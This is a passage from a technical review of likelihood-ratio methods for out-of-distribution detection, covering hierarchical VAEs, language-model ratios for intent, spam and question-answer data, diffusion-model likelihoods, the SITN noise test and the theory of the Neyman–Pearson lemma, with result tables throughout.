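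With a three-layer model trained this way on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.684 for k = 1, 0.930 for k = 2 and 0.926 for the adaptive score. The adaptive score nearly matched the better k without using OOD data to choose it. In a five-layer model, it reached 0.942, while the four fixed values of k ranged from 0.927 to 0.958. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the adaptive score reached 0.980, about the same as the original ratio.

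Most of the improvement came from the training. With k fixed at 2, three hierarchical VAEs trained in other ways had AUROCs between 0.752 and 0.863 on SVHN, compared with 0.930 for the new model. Other photographs remained difficult to detect. For the new model trained on CIFAR-10, the adaptive score had an AUROC of 0.721 on CelebA and 0.633 on Places365, a collection of scenes. For the ordinary hierarchical VAE, the AUROCs were 0.398 and 0.401, both worse than guessing.

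### Is it a likelihood ratio?

Havtorn and colleagues motivate the score by analogy with a standard likelihood ratio test, which compares how well a full model and a restricted one fit the data. But here both terms have the same prior, decoder and log p(x), and differ only in where the latent values come from. In the photograph model, the second bound at k = 2 is 54.3 bits per dimension, while storing the raw pixels takes 8, so it hardly estimates the image's likelihood.

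The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives no reason to expect the familiarity score, L>k − L, to work. The lemma concerns two data distributions, which can be produced here by exponentiating and rescaling the two bounds, as with the refitted bound in likelihood regret. In the score, the looser bound then stands in for familiar data and the ordinary bound for OOD data. This would be the best test if OOD data followed the distribution given by the ordinary bound, but that bound approximates the distribution the VAE learned from its own training data. The case for the score rests instead on how the layers divide detail and content.

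The score can also work against detection because the ordinary bound enters with a minus sign. Where plain likelihood already ranks OOD data below familiar data, the minus sign makes the OOD data look more familiar. The second bound must then fall by even more than the ordinary bound to make up for this.

### Retests

Havtorn and colleagues' own results include a loss of this kind. With SVHN as in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the AUROC fell from 0.992 for the ordinary bound to 0.939 for the ratio. The benchmark in *Resultant*, by Li and colleagues, found much larger losses. The likelihood column comes from a VAE with a single latent layer:

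| In-distribution and OOD data | Likelihood | Layer-wise ratio | Adaptive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.642 | 0.347 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.630 | 0.360 |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 | 0.805 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.077 | 0.523 | 0.867 |

A detector that finds house numbers among photographs with an AUROC of 0.942 thus does worse than guessing when the datasets are swapped. The original ratio's drop from 0.939 to 0.642 is harder to explain. Part of it may come from k, which Havtorn and colleagues had chosen with access to the OOD data. *Resultant* attributes the losses to differences in entropy between the datasets, but its derivation treats a high ratio as a sign of familiar data, while the original definition treats it as a sign of OOD data. The minus sign in front of the ordinary bound is a simpler explanation for the losses.

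The method also needs a chain of conditional priors to resample the low layers from. *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* (2023) notes that the score is hard to apply to hierarchical models built differently. It used a different score for its own model and reached 0.897 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Huynh and Schmah adapted the ratio to medical scans in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Images Using Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders*.

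Layer sizes also matter. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, kept the total size of three-layer models fixed and made each layer a constant fraction of the size of the one below. The best fraction was 0.75 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 for MNIST and 0.25 for CIFAR-10, and in each case the ratio detected OOD data better than it did with the layout of Havtorn and colleagues. Finding the best fraction also requires OOD data. But for each training set, the same fraction was best against nearly every OOD dataset they tried, so a fraction tuned on one OOD dataset may also work for others.

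For CIFAR-10, fractions above 0.25 put more information about the image into the top layer, yet detection got worse. Williamson and colleagues suspect overfitting. Alternatively, a top layer with more capacity may also be able to represent unfamiliar content, in which case the model fills in the right details and the ratio stays low.

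## Do likelihood ratios work with language and diffusion models?

Most of the detectors described so far score small images, and their designers had to build or borrow a reference model. For text, a large pretrained language model can serve as the reference because it already approximates the probability of ordinary language. The earliest ratio detectors for sentences instead used a reference trained on a corrupted copy of the training data, as in Ren and colleagues' method.

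### Noised dialogue

A voice assistant sorts each request into an intent, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather, and should detect requests that fit none of its intents. In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) trained one LSTM on familiar requests and a smaller background LSTM on noised copies of them. They made the copies by replacing each word with probability 0.5, which worked better than 0.1, 0.3 or 0.7.

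They tried three ways of drawing the replacement word: uniformly from the vocabulary, in proportion to each word's frequency, and in proportion to the square root of its frequency. If one word is 10,000 times as common as another, the first scheme draws both equally often, the second draws the common word 10,000 times as often, and the third 100 times as often.

One of their two benchmarks, ROSTD, contains about 4,600 OOD requests. The annotators who wrote them had seen examples of every familiar intent, and other annotators checked the results. "Fix a pot of coffee" is one such request. For the other benchmark, SNIPS, Gangal and colleagues held out some of seven intents as OOD data. Both are near-OOD tests, since every sentence is something a person might say to an assistant. The AUROCs were:

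| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Ratio, uniform replacement | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| Ratio, replacement by frequency | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| Ratio, replacement by square root of frequency | 0.964 | 0.927 |

On ROSTD, two of the three schemes give the ratio a lower AUROC than the likelihood, although Gangal and colleagues write that the ratio always beats the likelihood. With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD requests, all three schemes also raise the false positive rate, from 19% to between 20% and 42%. The best scheme differs between the benchmarks, so a designer must also choose the scheme without OOD data.

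Class labels also helped. Gangal and colleagues replaced the main LSTM with one that learns a distribution p(x|y) for each intent y, and computed p(x) as the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over the intents. On ROSTD this raised the AUROC of the plain likelihood to 0.974, and the best ratio was only slightly higher at 0.982. On SNIPS taking the ratio mattered more than the labels. The label-based likelihood had an AUROC of 0.852, and the best ratio had 0.958.

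### A pretrained model as the reference

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a pretrained language model as the reference and a copy fine-tuned on in-distribution text as the main model:

score(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

(The paper uses the opposite sign.) They start from Zhang and Wischik's OOD proxy framework. Almost every possible string of characters is gibberish, so a uniform reference describes text that no user will send. Using a pretrained model as the reference instead assumes that unfamiliar text will still be meaningful language.

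By the chain rule, the score is the sum of how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of each token (a word or word fragment). Suppose a model fine-tuned on legal documents gives "held" a probability of 0.20 after "the court", up from 0.05 before fine-tuning. Then "held" adds log 4, or 1.39 nats, to the score. If the probability of "the" after "of" rises only from 0.30 to 0.31, it adds 0.03 nats. Grammar and common phrases mostly cancel because the pretrained model had already learned them.

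Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. They did most of the fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A single copy of the network can then compute both likelihoods, one with the added matrices switched on and the other with them off, although each text still takes two passes. Anyone who has fine-tuned an open model already has everything the method requires.

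### Far-OOD text and the effect of length

The far-OOD tests used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, as the in-distribution data. When the OOD data was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the plain likelihood from Llama-7B had an AUROC of 0.008 and the ratio had 1.000. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.002 on image captions and 0.014 on news headlines, while the ratio had 1.000 on both.

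Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to length. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the other texts, and every additional token lowers the log-likelihood. In an invented example, a post of 300 tokens at 2.5 nats each has a log-likelihood of −750, while a review sentence of 20 tokens at 4 nats each has a log-likelihood of −80. The sentence looks far more familiar by log-likelihood, although each of its tokens is harder to predict.

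If fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood by 0.3 nats per token on the post and lowers it by 0.1 on the sentence, the ratio scores are +90 and −2, which is the right order. But length now helps the detector, because a long familiar text accumulates a larger score than a short one. A familiar post of ten tokens would score +3, barely above the unfamiliar sentence. The difference in length therefore helps make these pairs both hard for the likelihood and easy for the ratio. A fairer baseline would divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens.

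Length can't explain all of these results, though. On IMDB, a set of full film reviews, the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.755, so there was no reversal to correct. The ratio still reached 1.000.

### Near-OOD requests

For near-OOD data, Zhang and colleagues used ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150, a set of requests with 150 familiar intents and a separate group that belongs to none of them. They reran earlier methods on the same splits. The last column is a method by Podolskiy and colleagues that uses the intent labels, which the others do without:

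| Dataset | Llama-7B likelihood | Llama-7B ratio | Gangal and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.955 | 0.963 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.883 | 0.902 | 0.982 |

The ratio was the best label-free method on all three datasets, but its false positive rate on CLINC150 was still 38% at a true positive rate of 95%. Using labels reduced this to 9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help most on CLINC150 because its 150 classes carry much more information than the five familiar classes in their version of SNIPS.

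In 2022, Jin and colleagues tested the same kind of ratio with GPT-2, a much smaller model, and found it inferior to their own method, which is based on contrastive learning. This trains a network to place related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ratio's better result in their comparison to the size of the newer models and their training data. This is plausible, but their near-OOD comparison has no GPT-2 ratio on the same splits. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters also changed the AUROC by at most 0.002, so if scale is the explanation, its benefit had levelled off by 7 billion.

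### Spam

Spam filtering tests the assumption that unfamiliar text is ordinary language. Here legitimate messages are in-distribution and spam is OOD. These are the AUROCs with Llama-7B, first with the pretrained model as the reference and then with a reference fine-tuned on spam:

| Messages | Likelihood | Ratio, pretrained reference | Ratio, spam reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
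| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

The pretrained reference greatly improves detection on the first two sets and worsens it on SMS. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words to evade filters, and that the SpamAssassin messages contain technical headers that don't resemble normal prose. Misspellings are improbable under both models, so subtraction cancels the evidence that identifies the spam. The larger Llama did even worse on SMS, at 0.810.

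The setup in the last column is close to that of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, since the reference model has learned from real examples of the OOD data. But the method's main attraction is that it doesn't need such examples, and when labelled spam is available, an ordinary classifier does about as well. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama, had AUROCs from 0.997 to 1.000 on the four sets.

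### Questions and generated answers

A specialized question-answering system should decline questions from outside its field, but a short question gives a detector little information. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer first, then score both the question and the answer. Their example is MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics. Asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it divided 30 states by 50, multiplied the result by 50 and answered 30. This answer shows more clearly than the question does that the model was working outside its field.

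They compared four ratios: for the question q, for the answer a by itself, for the two together, and for the answer given the question. Three of them are linked by the chain rule:

score(q, a) = score(q) + score(a | q)

The AUROCs below use models with 7 billion parameters. MATH contains competition problems, CaseHOLD legal questions and PubMedQA medical ones. The OOD questions come from BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks):

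| In-distribution and OOD questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| MATH and PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| CaseHOLD and BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| CaseHOLD and PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| PubMedQA and BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |

Scoring the question and answer together helps for mathematics because the answer term outweighs a misleading question term. For law and BoolQ, both terms rank the questions in the wrong order, so their sum does too.

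The conditional score can fail this badly because it measures how much fine-tuning changed the response to a question. When the fine-tuned model samples an answer from its own distribution, the average of score(a | q) is the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model's answers to the pretrained model's. If fine-tuning makes the model turn a question about power plants into arithmetic, the response has changed a great deal, so the score is high and the question looks familiar. The score also grows with the length of the answer because it is summed over tokens.

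In Zhang and colleagues' full results, the score of the answer alone is the best of the four scores only for law, although they write that it consistently outperforms the others. But it is the only one that never falls far below chance, with a minimum of 0.496.

### Distances between features

A detector can also compare texts by their features, the numbers a network computes from each text. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) took features from a pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning it and measured how far each text lay from the training texts. They used either the distance to a near neighbour or the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the closest class average, scaled by the spread of the data.

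With 20 Newsgroups as in-distribution data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 on six far-OOD datasets and 0.990 on IMDB. The Llama ratio's perfect scores on these pairs are weak evidence for the ratio, because the Mahalanobis distance separates them using a much smaller model and no likelihoods.

Near-OOD data gave the opposite result. Uppaal and colleagues divided the topics in a news collection into familiar and unfamiliar ones. With pretrained features, the neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.816 and the Mahalanobis distance only 0.550. Fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify the familiar topics raised these to 0.925 and 0.877, but made far-OOD detection worse. They explain that pretrained features group texts by domain, with all news in one cluster. Fine-tuning splits that cluster by topic, and texts from other domains then fall between the topic clusters.

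A distance to the training data estimates only the density of familiar text, which amounts to assuming a uniform alternative. Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, make this objection and add a reference. With the sign used here, their score is

score(x) = 0.5 × (distance to the 10th-nearest Wikipedia text) − (distance to the 10th-nearest training text)

A text scores high if it lies close to the training data and far from general prose. This score is only loosely a likelihood ratio. In d dimensions, the logarithm of a density estimate based on the neighbour distance r is −d log r plus a constant, so a strict likelihood ratio would subtract the logarithms of the distances. Lin and Gu instead treat each distance as an unnormalized log-density and tune the factor of 0.5.

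They tested the score on held-out intents, which are near-OOD data, using features from a RoBERTa fine-tuned on labelled requests. Adding the Wikipedia term raised the AUROC from 0.944 to 0.980 on SNIPS and from 0.927 to 0.939 on Banking77, a set of banking questions. On CLINC150 and ROSTD, where the AUROC was already above 0.97, it rose by less than 0.003. With these features, the reference modestly improves a detector that already works, whereas in the far-OOD tests with raw text likelihoods, detection failed completely without the reference and succeeded with it.

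### Exact likelihoods from a diffusion model

Diffusion models raise the same question for images. Besides a lower bound on the log-likelihood, they can provide an accurate estimate of the log-density itself. At each noise level, the network's noise prediction indicates the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises. These directions define a smooth path with no randomness, which carries an input z(0) to a point z(1) that should look like Gaussian noise. The log-density is then

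log p(z(0)) = log p(z(1)) + total divergence along the path

The divergence is the rate at which neighbouring paths spread apart. If the paths double the distance between neighbouring points in one dimension, this term adds log 2. It corrects for stretching as a normalizing flow does, but in many tiny steps instead of a few large ones.

A better model of pixels doesn't remove the reversal. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 photographs, and it still gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN. They then trained a second diffusion model on features from ResNet-18, a network trained to classify CIFAR-10. The second model mostly gave the photographs higher likelihoods than the house numbers.

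### Does an encoded image need a reference?

Ding and colleagues went on to larger photographs, with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data. Three of their OOD sets are far-OOD, and one, ImageNet-O, is near-OOD. The table compares the likelihood with the distance to a near neighbour in the same features. The far-OOD columns are averages over the three sets:

| Encoder | Far-OOD, likelihood | Far-OOD, distance | Near-OOD, likelihood | Near-OOD, distance |
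|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained with labels | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2, no labels | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| DINO, no labels | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| MAE, no labels | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The choice of encoder matters far more than the choice of score. With MAE features, the likelihood showed a reversal on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, with an AUROC of 0.41. With three convolutional encoders, the neighbour distance beat the likelihood by 0.03 to 0.06 on average over all four sets. Ding and colleagues suspect that these encoders' features are harder to model because they contain 2,048 or more numbers instead of 768.

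The ViT result also depends on the encoder's earlier training. The encoder was trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes than ImageNet-1K, so its features may reflect kinds of object that count as out-of-distribution in this test.

How well the likelihood detects OOD images can depend on what the encoder was trained on. In a test on tissue images, those without tumours were in-distribution and those with tumours were OOD. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 with features from an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 with features from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

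Järve and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ResNet-18 classifiers trained on each in-distribution dataset, and their results were less encouraging:

| In-distribution data | Near-OOD, likelihood | Near-OOD, distance | Far-OOD, likelihood | Far-OOD, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 | 0.816 | 0.638 | 0.932 |

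With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.933 on SVHN and 0.865 on CIFAR-100. The ratio of two Glow models trained on pixels had reached only 0.668 on CIFAR-100. Labels probably account for much of this gain, since the encoder had learned to distinguish the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

On ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the likelihood performed close to chance for near-OOD data. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features, which treated them as uncorrelated, did better, at 0.709 for near-OOD and 0.772 for far-OOD data. The features therefore contained useful information that the diffusion model did not capture. Järve and colleagues suggest that the model was too small or poorly tuned. Ding and colleagues' experiments with DINOv2 fit this explanation, because diffusion models that assigned higher likelihoods to held-out familiar images also detected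 OOD images better.

Järve and colleagues also tried using log p(z(1)) alone, without the divergence term that accounts for stretching. This raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.873 to 0.894 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.522 to 0.591 on ImageNet-200, but slightly lowered it on CIFAR-100. The stretching term can therefore hurt detection in feature space too, as it did in the 2018 Glow experiments.

These results show that a likelihood can work without an explicit reference once an encoder has removed most of the pixel detail. But the encoder does part of the reference's job, since it discards the texture and other general statistics that a background model would cancel by subtraction. The choice of encoder also determines which differences between images count, much as Le Lan and Dinh found for the choice of coordinates. Neither study subtracts a reference likelihood in the same feature space, so they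 don't show whether doing so would improve detection further, though Lin and Gu's gains on text suggest that it might.

### Looking at the noise itself

The likelihood uses only a small part of the information in the path from image to noise. For Gaussian noise, log p(z) depends only on the sum of the squared values, so rearranging the values into a chessboard doesn't change it. Bomatter and colleagues propose a test called Signal in the Noise (SITN), which examines the values themselves. They train a continuous normalizing flow on pixels that, like the path described above, maps each image deterministically to a point in noise space. If the flow is accurate, a familiar CIFAR-10 image should become 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from N(0, 1).

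SITN checks two consequences of this. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the numbers with the bell curve, and a second statistic measures whether some spatial frequencies are stronger than others, as in a repeating pattern. SITN ranks each statistic against its values on held-out familiar images and uses the more extreme rank as the score. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 wrongly passes the typicality test but would fail the Anderson–Darling check.

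Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with the plain likelihood, the typicality test applied to single images, and the compression score of Serrà and colleagues with PNG. All six pairs are far-OOD:

| In-distribution and OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | Compression score | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
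| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN and CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The compression score corrects the standard reversal but fails when faces are the in-distribution data. Its result on CelebA and SVHN is 0.077, worse than the uncorrected likelihood. This can happen if adding the file size reduces the variation within each dataset more than it reduces the gap between them, because the remaining gap, still in the wrong direction, is then larger relative to that variation. The result also conflicts with the *Resultant* benchmark, where the same correction to a VAE reached 0.759 on CelebA and CIFAR-10. How well the correction works evidently depends on the model and on how the images were prepared.

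How images are resized can decide the outcome of such tests. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA images instead. Enlarging blurs images, and a detector can pick up the blur, so Bomatter and colleagues always shrank the larger images.

SITN's flow has difficulty turning large plain backgrounds into proper noise, even in familiar photographs, so some ordinary CIFAR-10 images receive the highest OOD scores. The comparison has no near-OOD pair and leaves out background-model ratios and likelihood regret. Ren and colleagues trained their background model without OOD data, so Bomatter and colleagues' objection that background models require such data applies only to some of them.

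### Brain recordings

Two of SITN's three developers also tested it outside vision. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a flow on two-second recordings of electrical activity in the brain, known as EEG. They made OOD data by altering the test recordings in ways that can happen by mistake in a clinic. These alterations are neither near-OOD nor far-OOD datasets in the usual sense, because the patients and their brain activity stay the same. The table gives the AUROCs for the strongest version of four alterations and for one of three changes of reference electrode:

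| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing frequencies above 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Sampling at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| Removing frequencies below 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.872 |
| Shuffling all channels | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.942 |
| Measuring against a single electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.998 |

The first two rows show the same reversal as the house numbers. Both alterations make the signal smoother, so each value is easier to predict from its neighbours and the entropy falls. Shuffling the channels leaves each channel as predictable as before but breaks the relations between them, and the likelihood detects this fairly well. A reference that captured only the smoothness of each channel might correct the reversal in the first two rows, but Bomatter and Gouk included no ratio or compression score.

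They also measured how much detection helps a classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy was 80.5% on unaltered recordings and 67.5% when half of the recordings had the wrong sampling rate. Rejecting recordings with SITN, at a threshold meant to discard 1% of familiar ones, raised accuracy on the mixed set to 80.7%. Rejecting those on which the classifier was least confident raised it only to 69.3%. On unaltered recordings, the confidence rule helped more, raising accuracy to 83.8% compared with 80.8% for SITN, because it removes familiar recordings that are hard to classify. Using both rules on the mixed set raised accuracy to 84.1%, with 43.7% of the recordings classified.

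## What does the optimality of the likelihood ratio guarantee?

Zhang and Wischik argue for the likelihood ratio using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that no other score separates two known distributions better. Their argument has three premises: the OOD inputs come from a single distribution, the designer knows this distribution, and the estimates of both densities are accurate wherever the detector uses them.

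Zhang and Wischik also distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection. An outlier is improbable under the training distribution, so low density is a reasonable sign of one. An OOD input, in their sense, comes from another specified source, which may produce inputs that are not outliers.

### No score detects every alternative

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that every score does no better than guessing on some OOD distribution, even if it uses the exact density of the familiar data. Any guarantee of better detection therefore needs an assumption about the OOD distribution. The proof works because a score reduces an input to one number, so many inputs share the same score. Moving probability between those inputs turns the familiar distribution into a different one with the same histogram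 of scores, so any threshold flags the same fraction of inputs from both.

In one of their examples, each familiar data point is a pair of independent values from N(0, 1), so its density depends only on its distance from the origin. The OOD points are drawn the same way, except that the sign of the second value is flipped whenever the two signs differ. They fill only two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the origin have the same distribution as those of the familiar points, so the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.5. The typicality test also fails because it depends only on the density. A likelihood ratio whose reference is a wider Gaussian centred on the origin fails too.

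The ratio with the correct reference does better. Half of the familiar points have opposite signs, which no OOD point does, so the ratio separates them perfectly from the OOD points. The other half tie with the OOD points. The AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and no detector can achieve a higher AUROC. But if the OOD points all have opposite signs, the same ratio gives them its highest familiarity score, and its AUROC falls to 0.25. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing likelihood ratios is useful only after researchers specify which OOD distributions matter.

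### Are the models wrong?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the image reversals to errors in the models, which would violate the premise of accurate densities. Like Kamkari and colleagues, they assume that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 never produces a house number, though they grant that nobody can test this. A perfect model would then give every house number zero density and so detect them all. Changing coordinates would not prevent this, because Le Lan and Dinh's constructions can reorder inputs with positive density but cannot rank an input with zero density above them.

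A model can make this error and still have a nearly optimal log-likelihood on familiar data. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 OOD images. A model that spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the OOD images gives each of them a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million it gives each familiar image. Its average log-likelihood on familiar data falls by only 0.01 nats. If there are just 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the log-likelihood falls by 0.0001 nats.

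The 2018 Glow results suggest that the error could be far smaller for house numbers. The model trained on photographs needed about 1,020 more bits per house number than a model trained on SVHN. If house numbers were a set of equally likely images, the photograph model would assign the whole set a probability of roughly 2 to the power −1,020. It would practically never generate a house number, and no test set of photographs could reveal this error.

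Zhang and colleagues also showed that a PixelCNN++ can use likelihood to separate clothing from handwritten digits while modeling clothing almost as well. When they trained it to raise the likelihood of clothing and lower that of digits, the AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats. Ordinary training apparently doesn't find this solution. However, the experiment needed digits for training, so this approach doesn't help when the OOD data is unknown.

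The typicality account instead places house numbers inside the true distribution of photographs, in a region with high density but little probability. Zhang and colleagues object that detection could then never be perfect, because some familiar images would be house numbers. This objection matters little in practice if the region's probability is tiny, since a detector could reject the whole region and wrongly reject very few familiar images.

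They also object that, if the in-distribution p and the out-distribution q overlap, a wrong model of p can detect out-of-distribution data better than a perfect one. The ratio p(x)/q(x), rescaled to sum to one, is itself a distribution, and its likelihood detects data from q at least as well as the likelihood under p does. To demonstrate this, they treated a pretrained Glow as the true source and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted new samples worse (3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45 for the true model) but detected CelebA faces better (an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96).

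Finally, they consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads is tossed 100 times, the sequence of 100 heads lies outside the typical set, yet it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability.

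Wang, Dai and colleagues, in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, favour the typicality account. Their test maps training images to white noise and flags any input that the same map does not turn into white noise. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may succeed because they compensate for errors in the model. We therefore can't tell from a test's success which of the two accounts is right.

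If the misestimation account is right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma does not explain why likelihood ratios work on the standard image pairs, because with exact densities there would be no reversal to correct. Subtracting the log-likelihoods would help because the two networks make similar errors on OOD images, and these errors cancel. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that flows learn pixel correlations that are not specific to their training data. It also fits Schirrmeister and colleagues' finding that a Glow worked better with another Glow as its reference than with a PixelCNN++, although the PixelCNN++ modelled images better. Shared errors would explain why the less accurate model was the better reference, which the lemma gives no reason to expect.

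### A different source or different content?

Even with perfect densities, a designer must decide what counts as OOD. Some researchers define it as an input from a different source, others as an input with different content, such as a new class. Zhang and Wischik prefer the definition by source because "semantics" is hard to define rigorously. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes detectors that rely on a classifier's features or uncertainty. Training a network only to separate cats from dogs does not require it to recognize an input that is neither, so it may confidently classify such an input as one or the other.

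An invented example shows how the reference settles the matter. Suppose 99% of the training photographs show a cat or a dog, and 99% show daylight, independently of the animal. One possible reference has the same lighting, but half of its pictures show other animals. Another has the same animals, but half of its pictures show night. A third varies both. The likelihood ratio scores, in nats, are:

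| Photograph | Varied animals | Varied lighting | Both varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog by day | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.37 |
| Dog at night | 0.68 | −3.91 | −3.23 |
| Fox by day | −3.91 | 0.68 | −3.23 |
| Fox at night | −3.91 | −3.91 | −7.82 |

With a threshold of zero, a detector that uses the reference with varied animals accepts the dog at night and flags the fox by day. Using the reference with varied lighting reverses both decisions. Better density estimates would not resolve the disagreement, because all the densities here are exact. The right reference depends on the detector's purpose. A cat-and-dog classifier may still label the dog at night correctly, but it has no correct label for a fox. Zhang and Wischik's definition avoids a separate theory of content, but the designer still has to decide what counts as content when choosing the reference.

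### Learning the alternative from unlabelled data

A system in use receives a stream of unlabelled inputs, some of which may be OOD. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, use this stream in place of the unknown OOD distribution. If a share π of the stream is OOD, its density is p_mix = (1 − π) p_in + π p_out. Dividing by p_in gives

p_mix(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π × p_out(x) / p_in(x)

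The right side rises whenever p_out/p_in rises, so the score log p_in(x) − log p_mix(x) ranks inputs exactly as the ideal ratio does. The designer needs neither labelled OOD examples nor the value of π, provided π is above zero. The score also works when OOD inputs lie where familiar data are dense, because many such inputs make the stream denser there than the familiar data alone would, even though each one looks familiar by itself.

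The drawback is that p_mix/p_in differs less between inputs than p_out/p_in does. Suppose p_out/p_in is 6 for one input and 0.2 for another, a thirtyfold difference. With π = 0.1, p_mix/p_in is 1.5 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so small estimation errors can reverse their order. In Blanchard and colleagues' error bound, errors in separating the stream from in-distribution data can grow by a factor of 1/π, which is 100 when one input in a hundred is OOD.

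They tested the method on 18 classification datasets, with one class as in-distribution data and the other as OOD. They estimated densities by placing a small Gaussian on each example. These are the AUROCs on four of the datasets, first for the familiar density alone and then for the ratio at different values of π:

| Dataset | Density alone | π = 0.5 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
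| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.695 | 0.618 | 0.520 |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |
| Heart disease | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.889 | 0.786 | 0.590 |

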